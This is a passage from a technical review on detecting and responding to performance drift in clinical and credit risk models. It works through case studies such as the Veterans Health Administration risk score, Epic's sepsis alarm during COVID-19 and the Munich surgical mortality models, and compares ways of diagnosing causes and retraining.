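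In simulations where the model raised the share of patients treated by 16 percentage points, measured recall was about 40% too low and measured precision about 65% too low. The correction recovered the true values, but it requires a good estimate of how well the treatment works. No test can prove that the estimate accounts for every difference between treated and untreated patients.

The death rate among patients without an alarm needs no correction if the model affects care only through its alarms. In the example, the 28 missed deaths are the same with or without the extra treatment. A hospital can therefore plot that rate on a control chart. A rise would mean that the model is missing more deaths or that unflagged patients have become sicker, but the rate does not measure false alarms.

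### Monitoring only untreated patients

*Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) uses only data from patients who received standard care, because the extra treatment cannot have changed their outcomes. Most of these patients have low predicted risks, so their recall or AUROC would be misleading. Calibration at each level of predicted risk remains valid if, among patients with the same prediction, treatment does not depend on anything else that affects their risk, or if any bias from treatment choices stays constant.

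The method works less well when staff trust the model too much. In one simulation, staff treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50%. Detection took much longer when the shift mainly affected high-risk patients, because few of them went untreated.

Feng and colleagues also found that retraining delays alarms. After a large simulated shift, the median alarm came 80 observations later for a continually retrained model than for a locked one. After a smaller shift, the chart raised an alarm in fewer than half of the runs, because retraining often restored calibration before enough evidence had built up. A late alarm is therefore not necessarily a failure, since the model may have been recovering. Retraining also leaves less data for monitoring, because the method requires separate patients for each.

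They then applied the chart to past records from San Francisco, using a model that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery. The chart for the locked model began to rise in May 2020 but did not raise an alarm until late that year, at least several months after the shift began. The chart for a retrained version raised no alarm, but it started only in October 2020, so it doesn't show how that version would have performed in the spring.

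### Models that stayed stable

The Amsterdam blood-culture model passed its monthly checks from October 2021 to September 2022. The monitored patients included 328 with COVID-19, although the training data had none, and the share of patients admitted to hospital fell outside its control limits. Schinkel and colleagues still found an average AUROC of 0.78, within the 0.75 to 0.81 range from earlier validations. The monthly charts are weak evidence of stability because a month with an AUROC of 0.68 did not trigger an alert. The average is stronger evidence because it is based on about 400 positive cultures, which makes it accurate to within roughly 0.02. Doctors could not see the scores, so the model could not distort the results by influencing treatment.

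*Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* followed models for delirium, sepsis and kidney injury at two German hospitals through 2021. Neither AUROC nor net benefit at the thresholds of interest differed significantly between years. At one hospital, however, the share of patients with a sepsis alert rose from 11.9% in 2018 to 17.2% in 2021, although 1.7% of patients had sepsis in both years. There were therefore seven patients with alerts for every patient with sepsis in 2018, and ten in 2021. The increase began before the pandemic, and the researchers link it to longer patient records. Calibration also shifted for sepsis at both hospitals and for delirium at one.

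Several things may explain why these models held up better than Munich's:

- Their inputs depended less on hospital routines. The Amsterdam model uses age, sex, vital signs and common laboratory values. The German team removed inputs such as tests that doctors order only for high-risk patients, whereas the Munich models used blood orders and consultations.
- The Amsterdam model is diagnostic, and van Amsterdam's theory predicts a stable AUROC for such models when the case mix changes. It also scores only patients whose doctors already suspect an infection, which may have kept its population more uniform.
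- The German researchers tested their models at the end of each stay, when the record was complete. That is an easier task than predicting a death before surgery.
- Neither study looked separately at the first weeks of the pandemic. The Amsterdam study began 18 months later, and the German one used yearly figures, in which a bad two months could disappear.

The last point may matter most, because Andonov and colleagues' model also did better again from June 2020. Stable inputs do not guarantee stable performance. Michigan's sepsis alarm failed partly because fever, an ordinary vital sign, no longer had the same relationship to sepsis.

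### Monitoring in live use

*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four unchanged models in routine use for 18 to 24 months. Each cell in the last two columns lists the values before deployment, in the first six months of use, and after that.

| Model predicts | Outcome known after | AUROC | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer to intensive care | 1–3 days | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 |
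| Sepsis | 3–14 days | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 |
| A diagnosis in outpatients | 2–8 weeks | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 |
| Adverse outcome after a scan | 7–30 days | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 |

In the first two models, calibration had clearly worsened within six months, while AUROC had barely moved. A team that tracked only AUROC would have noticed the decline late. Missing inputs and data delays increased before or together with the loss of calibration, while changes in patient demographics had little connection with it. These declines were gradual, so events may not follow the same order after a sudden shift.

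Treatment may explain part of the pattern, because acting on alarms lowers the outcome rate mostly among patients with high predictions, which reduces the calibration slope. But transfers to intensive care stayed between 8.7% and 9.1% of cases, which suggests that this effect was limited.

Other deployed models have held steady. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a 2026 review, cites a COVID-19 diagnostic model whose AUROC stayed around 0.70 (range 0.66 to 0.74) for 19 weeks. The same review reports that only 58.1% of US hospitals in a national sample monitored their AI after introducing it in 2024, mostly without continuous drift detection. Even the specialist radiology group described in *State of the AI* (2026), formed in 2019 to develop and deploy algorithms, began monitoring in earnest only in spring 2024.

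Routine monitoring can take little work. *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* (Faust, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) describes four people at the Mayo Clinic who take monthly turns checking a model that identifies patients in need of palliative care. The person on duty checks it every Monday and Thursday, which takes five to ten minutes if nothing is wrong. The team has no outcome labels, so they watch predictions and inputs. Most of the errors they logged were technical, such as an unavailable database or an expired certificate. One apparent decline in troponin tests was caused by a new laboratory code that the model didn't recognise.

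## Finding the cause and deciding whether to keep using the model

Performance can fall because of a broken data feed, a rarer outcome, a different mix of patients or customers, or a change in underlying risk, and each cause needs its own remedy. Retraining on faulty records, for example, builds their errors into the model. The hospital or bank also has to decide whether staff should keep using the model, usually before anyone knows the cause.

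### The order of the checks

Once chance is an unlikely explanation, it makes sense to start with quick checks that need no new outcomes and to leave the check that needs the most data for last.

| Check | What to compare | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Data pipeline and recording | The model's inputs with the records they came from | The two disagree, or an input jumps on the day of a software change |
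| Outcome rate | Precision before and after, with recall held fixed | Precision has changed, but recall and AUROC have not |
| Case mix | New performance with old performance reweighted to the new mix | The two match |
| Relation between inputs and outcome | Outcomes of similar patients before and after | Similar patients now have different outcomes |

The investigation starts with the pipeline because a fault there can look like any of the other causes. In the music-subscription example, the failed join made zero activity a weaker sign that a subscriber would leave, which looks exactly like concept drift.

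To make such faults visible, Leest and colleagues suggest storing facts about how the system produced each input, such as whether a join succeeded, how old the data were, which software version processed them, and the original code next to its translated value. A team can then compare these facts before and after the fall without waiting for outcomes.

The size of a fault, like the size of drift in general, doesn't reliably indicate how much harm it does. Leest and colleagues added five artificial faults to 12 weeks of subscription data, in which outcomes took 37 days to arrive. In week 6, a join failed for many subscribers, but repairing it would have helped little, and less than correcting a changed list of payment codes. In week 12, updating old activity records would even have lowered the F1 score. For a reason unrelated to the faults, the model also did much worse in week 8, when the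 share of subscribers leaving had nearly doubled.

Differences in an input's definition are harder to spot than missing data. In *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025) took a model that predicts unplanned readmission and moved it from an academic hospital to one serving mainly poorer patients, where its accuracy fell by 6.1%. Their analysis indicated that the number of emergency visits had shifted and that its link to readmission had changed. Because both had changed, they suspected the definition, and they found that the two hospitals extracted the visits differently. After they corrected this, the shift in inputs no longer caused a significant loss of accuracy in any subgroup.

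Some changes in equipment don't appear in any table of inputs. Finlayson and colleagues cite a hip-fracture model that had learned to rely on which scanner took the X-ray. Its performance dropped when researchers compared only images matched by scanner and similar details. A dated log of new machines, software updates and changed forms is therefore as useful here as a statistical test.

### A rarer outcome: the veterans' risk score

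The US Veterans Health Administration scores more than five million patients for their risk of being hospitalized or dying within 90 days. Several of its offices treat the top 10% as high-risk. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) tracked the score across 27.8 million yearly observations. Precision in the top 10% fell from 18.3% for December 2016 scores to 14.3% for December 2020 scores.

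Simple arithmetic explains nearly all of the fall:

Precision = recall × outcome rate ÷ share flagged

The table applies this to the published rates, so some figures differ from the paper's by a few tenths of a point.

| Scores from December | Outcome rate | Average prediction | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 3.76% | 3.7% | 48.4% | 18.2% |
| 2017 | 3.88% | 3.8% | 48.2% | 18.7% |
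| 2018 | 3.89% | 3.9% | 47.3% | 18.4% |
| 2019 | 3.13% | 3.9% | 50.2% | 15.7% |
| 2020 | 2.97% | 3.7% | 47.8% | 14.2% |

If recall had stayed at 48.4% and only the outcome rate had fallen to 2.97%, precision would have dropped to 14.4%. The rarer outcome therefore accounts for about 95% of the fall in precision. Kolla and colleagues also count 18,288 additional false positives, but these largely reflect the same drop in precision. The top 10% always contains the same share of patients, so when fewer of them have the event, more are false positives.

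This also explains why removing inputs did not help. Kolla and colleagues found 19 inputs that had shifted markedly, mostly measures of how much care patients used and which tests they had. When they retrained the model without the suspect inputs, precision fell just as much. At the lower outcome rate, a model would need a recall of 61% to bring precision back to 18.2%.

The arithmetic does not explain why the outcome became rarer. Kolla and colleagues link the sharpest changes to the pandemic, but the outcome rate fell most between the December 2018 and December 2019 scores. Follow-up for the 2019 scores ended in March 2020, so most of it came before the first US lockdowns. The study's pre-pandemic comparison ends with the 2018 scores and its pandemic comparison starts with the 2019 scores, so neither includes this drop. Something other than the pandemic probably caused most of the drop,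 perhaps a change in which hospital stays were recorded.

Recall also fell the following year, which accounts for about half of that year's loss of precision. The published interval for the change in recall runs from −4.9 to 0.3 percentage points, but the researchers calculated it by resampling only some of their patients. With more than 160,000 events in each year, a fall of two points is very unlikely to be due to chance.

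The model's average prediction for the 2020 scores was 3.7%, so it predicted about 25% more events than occurred. If only the case mix had changed, a correct model's average prediction would have fallen too. So either the risk for given inputs or the way inputs or outcomes were recorded must have changed. Kolla and colleagues did not measure changes in the relation between inputs and risk. AUROC stayed stable, but it would not have revealed a general fall in risk.

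Precision can also rise while the model gets worse, which is more dangerous because the figures look better. Suppose the outcome rate rises from 3.8% to 5% while recall in the top 10% falls from 48% to 42%. Precision rises from 18% to 21%, although the model finds a smaller share of the patients who will have the event. AUPR can also rise with the outcome rate, so a team that watches only precision or AUPR could conclude that the model has improved.

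### Separating changed patients from changed risks

One way to test whether a change in case mix explains a drop in performance is to estimate how the model would have performed in the past with today's mix. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (Wang, 2026) turns this test into a fixed procedure for lenders, who often judge a credit score by its KS statistic, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov gap between the score distributions of borrowers who repay and those who default.

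Wang first reweights the old loans so that each product has its current share, then reweights them again so that the borrowers' other characteristics match those of current borrowers. The procedure stops once reweighting explains enough of the fall in the KS statistic. In one simulation, two products swapped shares of 70% and 30%, and the statistic fell from 59.8% to 45.8%. Reweighting by product explained nearly all of this. In another simulation, the statistic fell from 74.6% to 27.3%, but the reweighted old loans still gave 75.4%, so the cause was a change in the relation between scores and repayment.

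These tests show that the arithmetic works when the cause is known, but Wang did not apply the procedure to real loans. In the second simulation, the borrowers' characteristics were identical in both periods by design, yet the classifier trained to tell the periods apart had an AUROC of 0.644. On fresh cases it should have been about 0.5, so the classifier had probably learned accidental details of its training data. A team should fit the classifier on some cases and calculate the weights for different ones.

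Because reweighting cannot supply kinds of patient missing from the old data, *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, by Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, compares risks only in a shared population, made up of the kinds of case that are reasonably common in both periods. If p(x) is how common a set of inputs was before and q(x) how common it is now, its share of the shared population is proportional to:

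p(x) · q(x) ÷ [p(x) + q(x)]

In this invented example, a hospital starts receiving patients from other hospitals, and "error" means the share of patients the model misclassifies.

| Patients | Old share | Old error | New share | New error | Share in shared population |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned | 80% | 5% | 50% | 5% | 70% |
| Emergency | 20% | 10% | 40% | 15% | 30% |
| Transferred | 0% | – | 10% | 30% | 0% |
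| All | 100% | 6.0% | 100% | 11.5% | 100% |

The shared population would have had an error of 6.5% in the old period and has one of 8.0% in the new. The total rise of 5.5 points therefore splits into three steps:

- From 6.0% to 6.5%, because emergency patients, who were always harder to classify, have become more common. Reweighting the old data may help.
- From 6.5% to 8.0%, because the model now does worse on the same kinds of patient. This is the part due to P(Y|X), and it calls for new outcomes or a missing input.
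- From 8.0% to 11.5%, because the hospital now treats patients who were rare or absent before. The team needs data on them.

With real records, the classifier that tells old cases from new ones replaces the three groups. If it is trained on equal numbers of both, each old case gets the weight c(x), its predicted probability of being new, and each new case gets 1 − c(x). These weights never exceed 1, so a few unusual patients cannot dominate the result as they can in importance weighting. But the method needs outcomes from both periods, and it works only for measures that average over individual cases, such as the error rate or the Brier score. It doesn't work for AUROC, which compares pairs of cases.

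Cai and colleagues tried the method on US census records, with a model that predicts whether a person has a job. A model trained on West Virginia data was 70% accurate there but only 61% accurate in Maryland, and much of the loss came from a change in P(Y|X). The researchers had deliberately left education out of the inputs. When they added it and retrained on West Virginia data, accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%.

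Another test used a model trained only on people aged 25 or under and evaluated on adults of all ages. The method attributed most of the performance drop to the last step, which covers people unlike those in the training data, and new data on all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%. When the training data included older people but too few of them, the method attributed more of the drop to the first step, and reweighting the existing data raised accuracy from 69% to 80%.

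On satellite photographs, the method showed why a popular form of domain adaptation, which trains a network to represent old and new cases similarly, had failed to help. The adapted network lost less accuracy to changed inputs but more to a change in the relationship between its internal features and the correct answer, so the total loss was no smaller.

Average accuracy can hide a much larger loss in one subgroup. Singh and colleagues test whether any subgroup above a chosen size has lost more accuracy than a chosen tolerance, then look for the inputs that could explain the loss. They applied this method to a model of public health insurance trained in Nebraska and used in Louisiana. Updating the model only for the affected subgroup, and only for the demographic inputs, gave an AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.73 after retraining for everyone and 0.69 before either update. The intervals for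 the two updates overlap widely, so the targeted update may be no better overall than retraining for everyone.

The second stage of their method lists every input that the test could not rule out as an explanation. With few patients, the test can rule out very little, so a long list may only mean there is too little data.

### Missing blood tests and missed deaths

Soon after a sudden shift, few hospitals have enough outcome data to formally divide a change in model performance among its causes. A rough calculation can still set limits on how much of the change one suspected cause explains, as in the case of a cancer model in Pennsylvania.

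In *Performance Drift in a Mortality Prediction Algorithm during the SARS-CoV-2 Pandemic*, Parikh, Zhang and colleagues (2022) studied a model that uses 159 inputs to predict death within 180 days. It prompts doctors to talk about end-of-life care with patients whose predicted risk is at least 10%. The study covered 237,336 appointments. Recall fell from 59.0% between January 2019 and February 2020 to 42.5% between June and December 2020. The share of appointments flagged as high-risk fell from 34.7% to 28.2%. Overall mortality and patients' ages, races and numbers of other illnesses were similar in the two periods.

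Parikh and colleagues suggest missing laboratory tests as a cause. The share of appointments with no recent blood test rose from 17.7% to 24.1%. In the later period, the model gave these appointments an average risk of 1.5%, compared with 14.0% for the rest. Before the pandemic, a missing test was probably a sign of health, but once it began, some sick patients stayed away from the laboratory, and the model may have scored them as healthy.

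Missing tests were probably only part of the cause. If the model never flags a patient without tests, and such patients are as likely to die as others, the original overall recall of 59.0% means recall was about 72% among patients with tests. If the only change was that the share of patients with tests fell to 75.9%, overall recall would fall to about 54%, which accounts for roughly 5 of the 16.5 points lost. Missing tests could explain more if the patients who skipped them were unusually ill, or if patients with some tests had fewer than before. Telephone and video appointments, the other possible cause, had an average score only 0.9 points lower than visits in person.

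The journal version, *Performance drift in a mortality prediction algorithm among patients with cancer* (2022), concludes more cautiously that fewer tests may have contributed. It also reports that calibration and overall discrimination did not decline markedly. This is compatible with a large fall in recall, because a modest drop in scores can move many patients from just above the 10% threshold to just below it while hardly changing their ranking.

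A check for missing values would have detected the change in testing within weeks, but it would not have shown whether the laboratory feed had broken or patients had stayed at home. Comparing the number of results in the model's data with the laboratory's own count would show which had happened. If the laboratory has the missing results, the feed needs repair; otherwise the tests were not done, and a missing result no longer means what it did before.

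### The sepsis alarm in spring 2020

The best-documented decision to stop using a model during a sudden shift concerns Epic's sepsis alarm. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted the alarm's alerts in four health systems before and after each system's first COVID-19 case, counting at most one alert per patient per day.

| Week beginning, in days from first case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
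|---|---|---|---|
| −21 | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| 0 | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 7 | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 14 | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 21 | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 35 | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Between the weeks beginning on days −21 and 21, the number of patients fell by 35%, but alerts rose by 43%. The cancelled operations explain part of the rise in the share of patients with an alert. Even if none of the missing patients would have set off an alert, the earlier week's 953 alerts among the later week's 6,634 patients would make 14%. The rest of the rise to 21% must come from sicker patients, COVID-19 itself or worse predictions.

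Wong and colleagues could not tell which, because they did not evaluate the alarm's accuracy. They add that even accurate alerts could have been unsuitable, because many hospitals had designed their response to alerts for bacterial sepsis.

The University of Michigan paused the alerts three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission, when nurses reported that there were too many. The hospital's committee for clinical AI made the decision, according to *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*. The committee's chair, Karandeep Singh, is an author of both papers, so the public explanation comes from the people who made the decision. The pause was justified even without a proven cause, because nurses had less time than usual and nobody could show that the additional alerts were finding more sepsis.

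### Choosing an interim measure

Switching the model off is only one option, and staff may then miss patients it would have found. The choice depends on whether the model still ranks patients well, whether the fault affects all of them, and what staff would use instead.

Keeping the model unchanged is reasonable when the fall comes from a rarer outcome or a harder mix of patients and the flagged group is still useful. For example, patients flagged by the veterans' score in 2020 were 4.8 times as likely to have the event as the average patient, the same as in 2016. Staff still need to know that fewer of the flagged patients will have the event. The share of high-risk veterans who receive a palliative care visit, one of the agency's quality measures, stayed between 2.6% and 2.9% from 2018 to 2020. But among those who received a visit, the share who neither went into hospital nor died within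 90 days rose from 61% to 69%.

A new threshold helps when the ranking holds but the predicted risks are wrong, or when the staff need more or fewer alarms. If the veterans' model overestimated everyone's odds by the same factor, a prediction of about 12% would now correspond to a true risk of 10%. But the agency flags the top 10% of patients, and correcting the probabilities would not change which patients those are. The cancer clinic could lower its threshold to find more of the patients who will die, but it would also have more conversations with patients who won't. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of sepsis alerts, but if COVID-19 had made the ranking unreliable, the remaining alerts might have been for the wrong patients.

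To restrict the model to unaffected groups, the team must first identify them. Outcomes accumulate too slowly in small groups, so the team will usually have to judge by whether a group's inputs and care have changed. For the cancer model, the clinic could withhold the score whenever recent blood tests are missing. The missing score would prompt the doctor to think about the patient's risk instead of being falsely reassured by a prediction of 1.5%.

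A simpler score is a safe replacement only if it works on the current patients. Traditional sepsis rules also use body temperature, so a virus that causes fever can distort their results too. Wong and colleagues note that early warning systems for sepsis had not reliably improved patients' outcomes. A hospital should calculate its fallback score in the background while the model is working normally, so that it can compare it with the model on recent patients when something goes wrong.

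If the alarm is no better than having none at any threshold, or if the team cannot tell and false alarms are taking staff away from urgent work, the team should turn it off. The software can keep calculating scores without showing them, so that the team can check their accuracy against new outcomes and decide when the model is fit to use again. The team must also tell staff that the alarm is off, or they may take the silence to mean that no patient is at risk.

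### Who decides, and on what signal

*The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* recommends a committee that includes both clinical and technical experts. Doctors and nurses report predictions that conflict with their own judgment, and the IT department reports software changes that could affect a model. The committee investigates these reports and decides what to do. It should also reply to whoever reported the problem, so that people keep reporting.

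A committee that meets monthly is too slow to respond to a sudden change. It should authorise a named person on each shift to pause alarms at once, but the committee should decide whether to turn them back on. The supplier can advise on the cause, but the hospital should make these decisions because only it knows how much time its staff have and what they will do without the alarm.

Agreeing on triggers for action beforehand prevents arguments during a crisis. Wang's procedure for lenders uses a 20% fall in the KS statistic as an example limit. The lender investigates the cause only if the whole 95% interval for the change lies beyond that limit. If the interval includes the limit but excludes zero, the lender monitors the model more often. If it includes zero, the lender takes no action.

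That rule is too strict for a hospital with few events. In Munich, the interval for the change in AUROC ran from a small improvement to a severe decline, so under the rule, no action would have been taken. Strong suspicion should be enough to pause a model, because a pause is easy to reverse. Rebuilding the model should require firmer evidence, because it is expensive and can introduce new faults.

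The alert counts show how an early trigger might work. Usually, 9–10% of patients had a sepsis alert. A trigger at one and a half times that share, about 14%, would have gone off in the week beginning on day 14. A trigger based on the number of alerts, set at 25% above usual, would have gone off a week later because the falling number of patients masked the rise. These are pooled figures, and a single hospital would need wider limits. Neither trigger would ever go off for a model that always flags the top 10%, so the team would have to watch the inputs and the average prediction instead.

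A hospital with an alarm like Munich's might agree on these rules:

- If the share of missing values doubles for any of the ten most important inputs, the technical team checks the pipeline the same day.
- If the share of patients with an alarm is one and a half times its usual level for a week, the committee reviews the model within two working days.
- If a CUSUM chart signals too many missed deaths, the committee reviews recent cases and considers a lower threshold.
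- If several wards report that alarms are disrupting care, the person on duty may pause them immediately.

The numbers in each rule should come from the hospital's own past data, as with any drift detector. Each rule also needs a named person to act on it and a deadline, because staff can ignore an alarm about the model as easily as an alarm about a patient.

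## Retraining: when to do it and on which data

Once a team has ruled out chance and a broken data feed, it has to decide how much of the model to change. The smallest update adjusts one number and needs few new outcomes. A complete rebuild can fix far more, but a hospital with 11 deaths a month may wait years for enough data. The right size of update therefore depends on what went wrong and how many events have occurred since the shift.

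### Four sizes of update

A logistic regression computes the logarithm of the odds by multiplying each input by a coefficient, summing the results and adding a constant, the intercept. Vergouwe, Debray and colleagues (2017) distinguish three ways to update such a model, and a fourth option is to build a new one.

| Update | What the team estimates again | What it can repair |
|---|---|---|
| Shift the intercept | One number | Risks that are all too high or all too low |
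| Recalibrate | Two numbers, intercept and slope | Also risks that are too extreme or not extreme enough |
| Refit | Every coefficient, or every tree | Also a ranking that is wrong because inputs have changed meaning |
| Rebuild | Also the choice of inputs, model type and settings | Also missing inputs or a new definition of the outcome |

The first two updates work for any kind of model, because they change only its output:

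ln(new odds) = α + β · ln(old odds)

Shifting the intercept means estimating α and leaving β at 1. If a model predicted 125 deaths and 100 occurred, α is about ln(100/125), or −0.22. That shift multiplies every patient's odds by 0.8, so a predicted risk of 10% becomes 8.2%. As long as β is positive, neither update changes how patients rank by predicted risk, so AUROC and AUPR stay the same.

*External validation of five predictive models for postoperative cardiopulmonary morbidity* reports the results of applying the three updates to one model, which predicts complications after lung surgery, with data from Chinese patients. Shifting the intercept roughly halved everyone's predicted odds. Recalibration also made every coefficient about a third larger. Refitting changed each coefficient separately and reversed the one for open-chest surgery, which raised the predicted odds of complications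 by 64% in the original model and lowered them by 60% in the refitted one. Surgeons at that hospital may choose open surgery for different patients, but refitting on too little data can also produce such reversals by chance. All three updates gave adequate calibration, and refitting raised the AUROC only from 0.69 to 0.70 (interval 0.64–0.76).

The number of events limits how much each kind of update can help. With the 22 deaths of Munich's first wave, an intercept shift is uncertain by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, so it would help only if the predictions were badly off. With 100 deaths, the factor is 1.2. A single coefficient is harder to estimate. If half the deaths were emergencies, the odds ratio for emergency admission would be uncertain by a factor of 2.3 with 22 deaths and 1.5 with 100, and the Munich models used hundreds of inputs. Adding the old patients to the training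 data makes the estimates more precise but also pulls them towards the old relationships.

### Choosing the simplest update that is good enough

Vergouwe and colleagues choose among the updates with a series of tests. They first test whether a fully refitted model fits the new patients significantly better than the old model, and keep the old model if it doesn't. Otherwise, they compare the refitted model with one that changes only the old model's intercept, then with a recalibrated one, and choose the first of these simpler updates that does about as well.

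These tests are for regression models. *A nonparametric updating method to correct clinical prediction model drift* (Davis, Greevy and colleagues, 2019) presents a procedure that also works for decision trees and neural networks. It applies each update to random resamples of the new data and measures accuracy on the patients left out of each resample, so that a complex update does not appear more accurate just because it fits noise. It then selects the simplest update whose accuracy is not significantly worse than the best.

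In simulations, the procedure generally chose the update that the cause called for:

- No update when nothing had changed.
- No update or a modest recalibration after a change in case mix.
- A new intercept after a change in the outcome rate.
- Refitting after a change in the link between inputs and outcome.

The chosen updates were calibrated at least as well as more complex ones. But on hospital admissions of US veterans, small samples led the procedure to choose simpler updates than later performance justified. A recommendation not to update the model may therefore only reflect a sample with too few deaths to reveal a problem.

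Several studies found that simple updates were enough. *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* found that any regular updating was better than none, but refitting never did better than recalibration and often needed much more data to match it. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* reports similar AUROCs for every updating method in the New York models of COVID-19 survival, where a new intercept alone corrected calibration almost as well as full recalibration. Ma, Jia and Zhang, in *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys*, found a new intercept more reliable than refitting when there were few current outcomes and the error was mainly the same for everyone.

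Unnecessary updates can slightly worsen a model's calibration. In simulations with a constant event rate, *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment* found that updated models were less well calibrated than the model that was not updated, because each update added some random error.

Recalibration cannot correct a model if the same inputs now predict a different risk for only some patients. When Munich staff ordered blood as a precaution, the risk fell among patients with orders and stayed the same among the rest, so no single intercept or slope corrects both groups. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* gives the same reason for re-estimating individual effects, and advises measuring a model's performance on the new data before updating it.

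Retraining on a mixture of old and new outcome labels can make a model worse. Rahmani, Thapa and colleagues, who work for Dascena, a maker of sepsis tools, tested this in *Assessing the effects of data drift on the performance of machine learning* (2022). Using records from four hospitals, they switched to a newer definition of sepsis midway through a simulation. XGBoost models retrained on old cases with old labels and new cases with new labels mostly did worse than the unchanged model. When they relabelled all the old cases by the new definition, the retrained model reached an AUROC of 0.877, compared with 0.852 for the unchanged one. In a separate simulation of a major event such as the pandemic, the retrained model reached 0.868, compared with 0.811 for the unchanged one. Results for neural networks were mixed.

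### The Munich retraining study

Andonov and colleagues retrained their models right after the first wave and found that the new versions then did worse than the old ones. They concluded that retraining too early can harm a model when the change is temporary. Their study is the most direct test of retraining after a sudden shift, but its results don't establish that conclusion.

The researchers built an XGBoost model and a neural network on data up to March 2020, then rebuilt both on data up to May 2020. First-wave patients made up about 2% of the enlarged training set. The table shows AUROCs. "Held-out" patients come from the same period as each model's training data.

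| Model | Data up to | Held-out | Jun–Sep 2020 | Oct 2020–May 2021 | Jun–Oct 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | March 2020 | 0.951 | 0.931 | 0.944 | 0.944 |
| XGBoost | May 2020 | 0.923 | 0.907 | 0.942 | 0.937 |
| Neural network | March 2020 | 0.942 | 0.907 | 0.958 | 0.899 |
| Neural network | May 2020 | 0.877 | 0.747 | 0.912 | 0.884 |

For June to September 2020, AUPR also fell, from 0.150 to 0.052 for XGBoost and from 0.160 to 0.041 for the neural network.

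The old and new models seem to have been scored on different patients. For June to September, the old XGBoost model's recall of 0.672 fits 41 of the 61 deaths in that period, while the new model's recall of 0.462, with an interval of 0.192 to 0.749, fits 6 of 13. The other published figures imply a test set of roughly 1,270 patients, about a fifth of the 6,504 who had surgery. For October to May, the new model's interval fits about 180 deaths, but only 125 patients died. The paper does not explain either difference.

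The results for June to September are very uncertain because there were only 13 deaths. The two XGBoost models differ in AUROC by 0.024, and their published intervals imply an interval of about −0.02 to 0.07 for that difference. For AUPR, Boyd and colleagues' formula gives the new model an interval of 0.005 to 0.39, which includes the old model's 0.150. The interval for the neural network's loss of 0.16 is about 0.01 to 0.31, which barely excludes zero.

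The new models were also worse on held-out patients, about 98% of whom had surgery before the pandemic. On these patients, XGBoost's AUROC fell by 0.028, slightly more than in June to September, and the neural network's fell by 0.065. This is evidence against the idea that retraining mainly taught the models the temporary conditions of the first wave, because they should then have done about as well as before on ordinary patients.

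A more likely cause is that the researchers searched for new settings each time they built a model. The first XGBoost model used 587 inputs and the second used 275, so the two differ in much more than the added patients. With three fifths of the data used for training, first-wave deaths would have been only about 13 of some 540. So few seem unlikely to have caused losses of this size on ordinary patients.

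The new XGBoost model later scored almost the same as the old one, although nobody had updated it again. This could mean that the patients had changed, or that the 13 deaths were unusually hard to predict. Retraining on temporary conditions can do harm, but the researchers would have had to keep the settings fixed and score both versions on the same patients to measure that harm.

### Running the old and new models side by side

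Andonov and colleagues advise running the old and updated models in parallel for a time. The software scores every patient with both models, staff see only one model's scores, and the team compares the two as outcomes arrive. If conditions return to normal, the old model is still available.

Scoring the same patients with both models also makes the comparison more precise. The team sets the two thresholds so that both models flag the same share of patients, then looks only at the deaths that just one model caught. Suppose that, of 61 deaths in four months, the old model alone caught 14 and the new model alone caught 4. If the models were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 3% of the time. A difference this large would give the team a usable answer within four months.

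The comparison is fair only if the new model's training data don't include the patients used to test it. Extra care after the visible model's alarms can also distort the comparison, just as such care distorts recall and precision. The team should usually keep showing the old model's scores until the new model has proved better. If the old model is known to be unsafe, staff should see neither model's scores in the meantime.

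### Updates triggered by drift

In Toronto, Subasri and colleagues report that updating a model when they detected drift worked better than updating it at fixed intervals or leaving it locked during the pandemic. Their drift detector compared samples of 1,000 hospital encounters, and a p-value below 0.01 triggered an update on the previous 60 days of data.

The reported AUROC gain of 0.44 during the pandemic is not believable. AUROC cannot exceed 1, so the locked model would have had to score 0.56 or less, close to chance. Yet the study's model had AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.87 for different groups of diagnoses in data from 2019 and 2020. A misplaced decimal point could explain the figure, but nothing in the paper confirms this.

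The researchers also appear to have chosen the settings using the same months in which they measured the benefit. They trained the original model on data up to 2018, then compared many p-value limits, sample sizes and amounts of recent data in a simulation from March 2019 to August 2020. They describe no test of the chosen settings on a later period, so part of the gain may come from picking settings that happened to suit those months.

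Another weakness of the comparison with fixed intervals is that the scheduled updates came every 7 to 60 days, while the best triggered version used a spacing of 120 days. The triggered updates may have done better because they were less frequent, whether or not the detector picked the right moments. The study is some evidence that updating helped in Toronto, but it does not show by how much. Subasri and colleagues say other services would need to choose their own settings.

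### Retraining on a schedule

Scheduled retraining works best where outcomes are common and arrive quickly. Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, studied a model at an emergency department in Perth, Australia, that predicts from the first assessment whether a patient will be admitted. The hospital knows the outcome soon afterwards. About 30% of patients are admitted, so the department collects more outcomes in a day than the Munich hospital did in the whole first wave.

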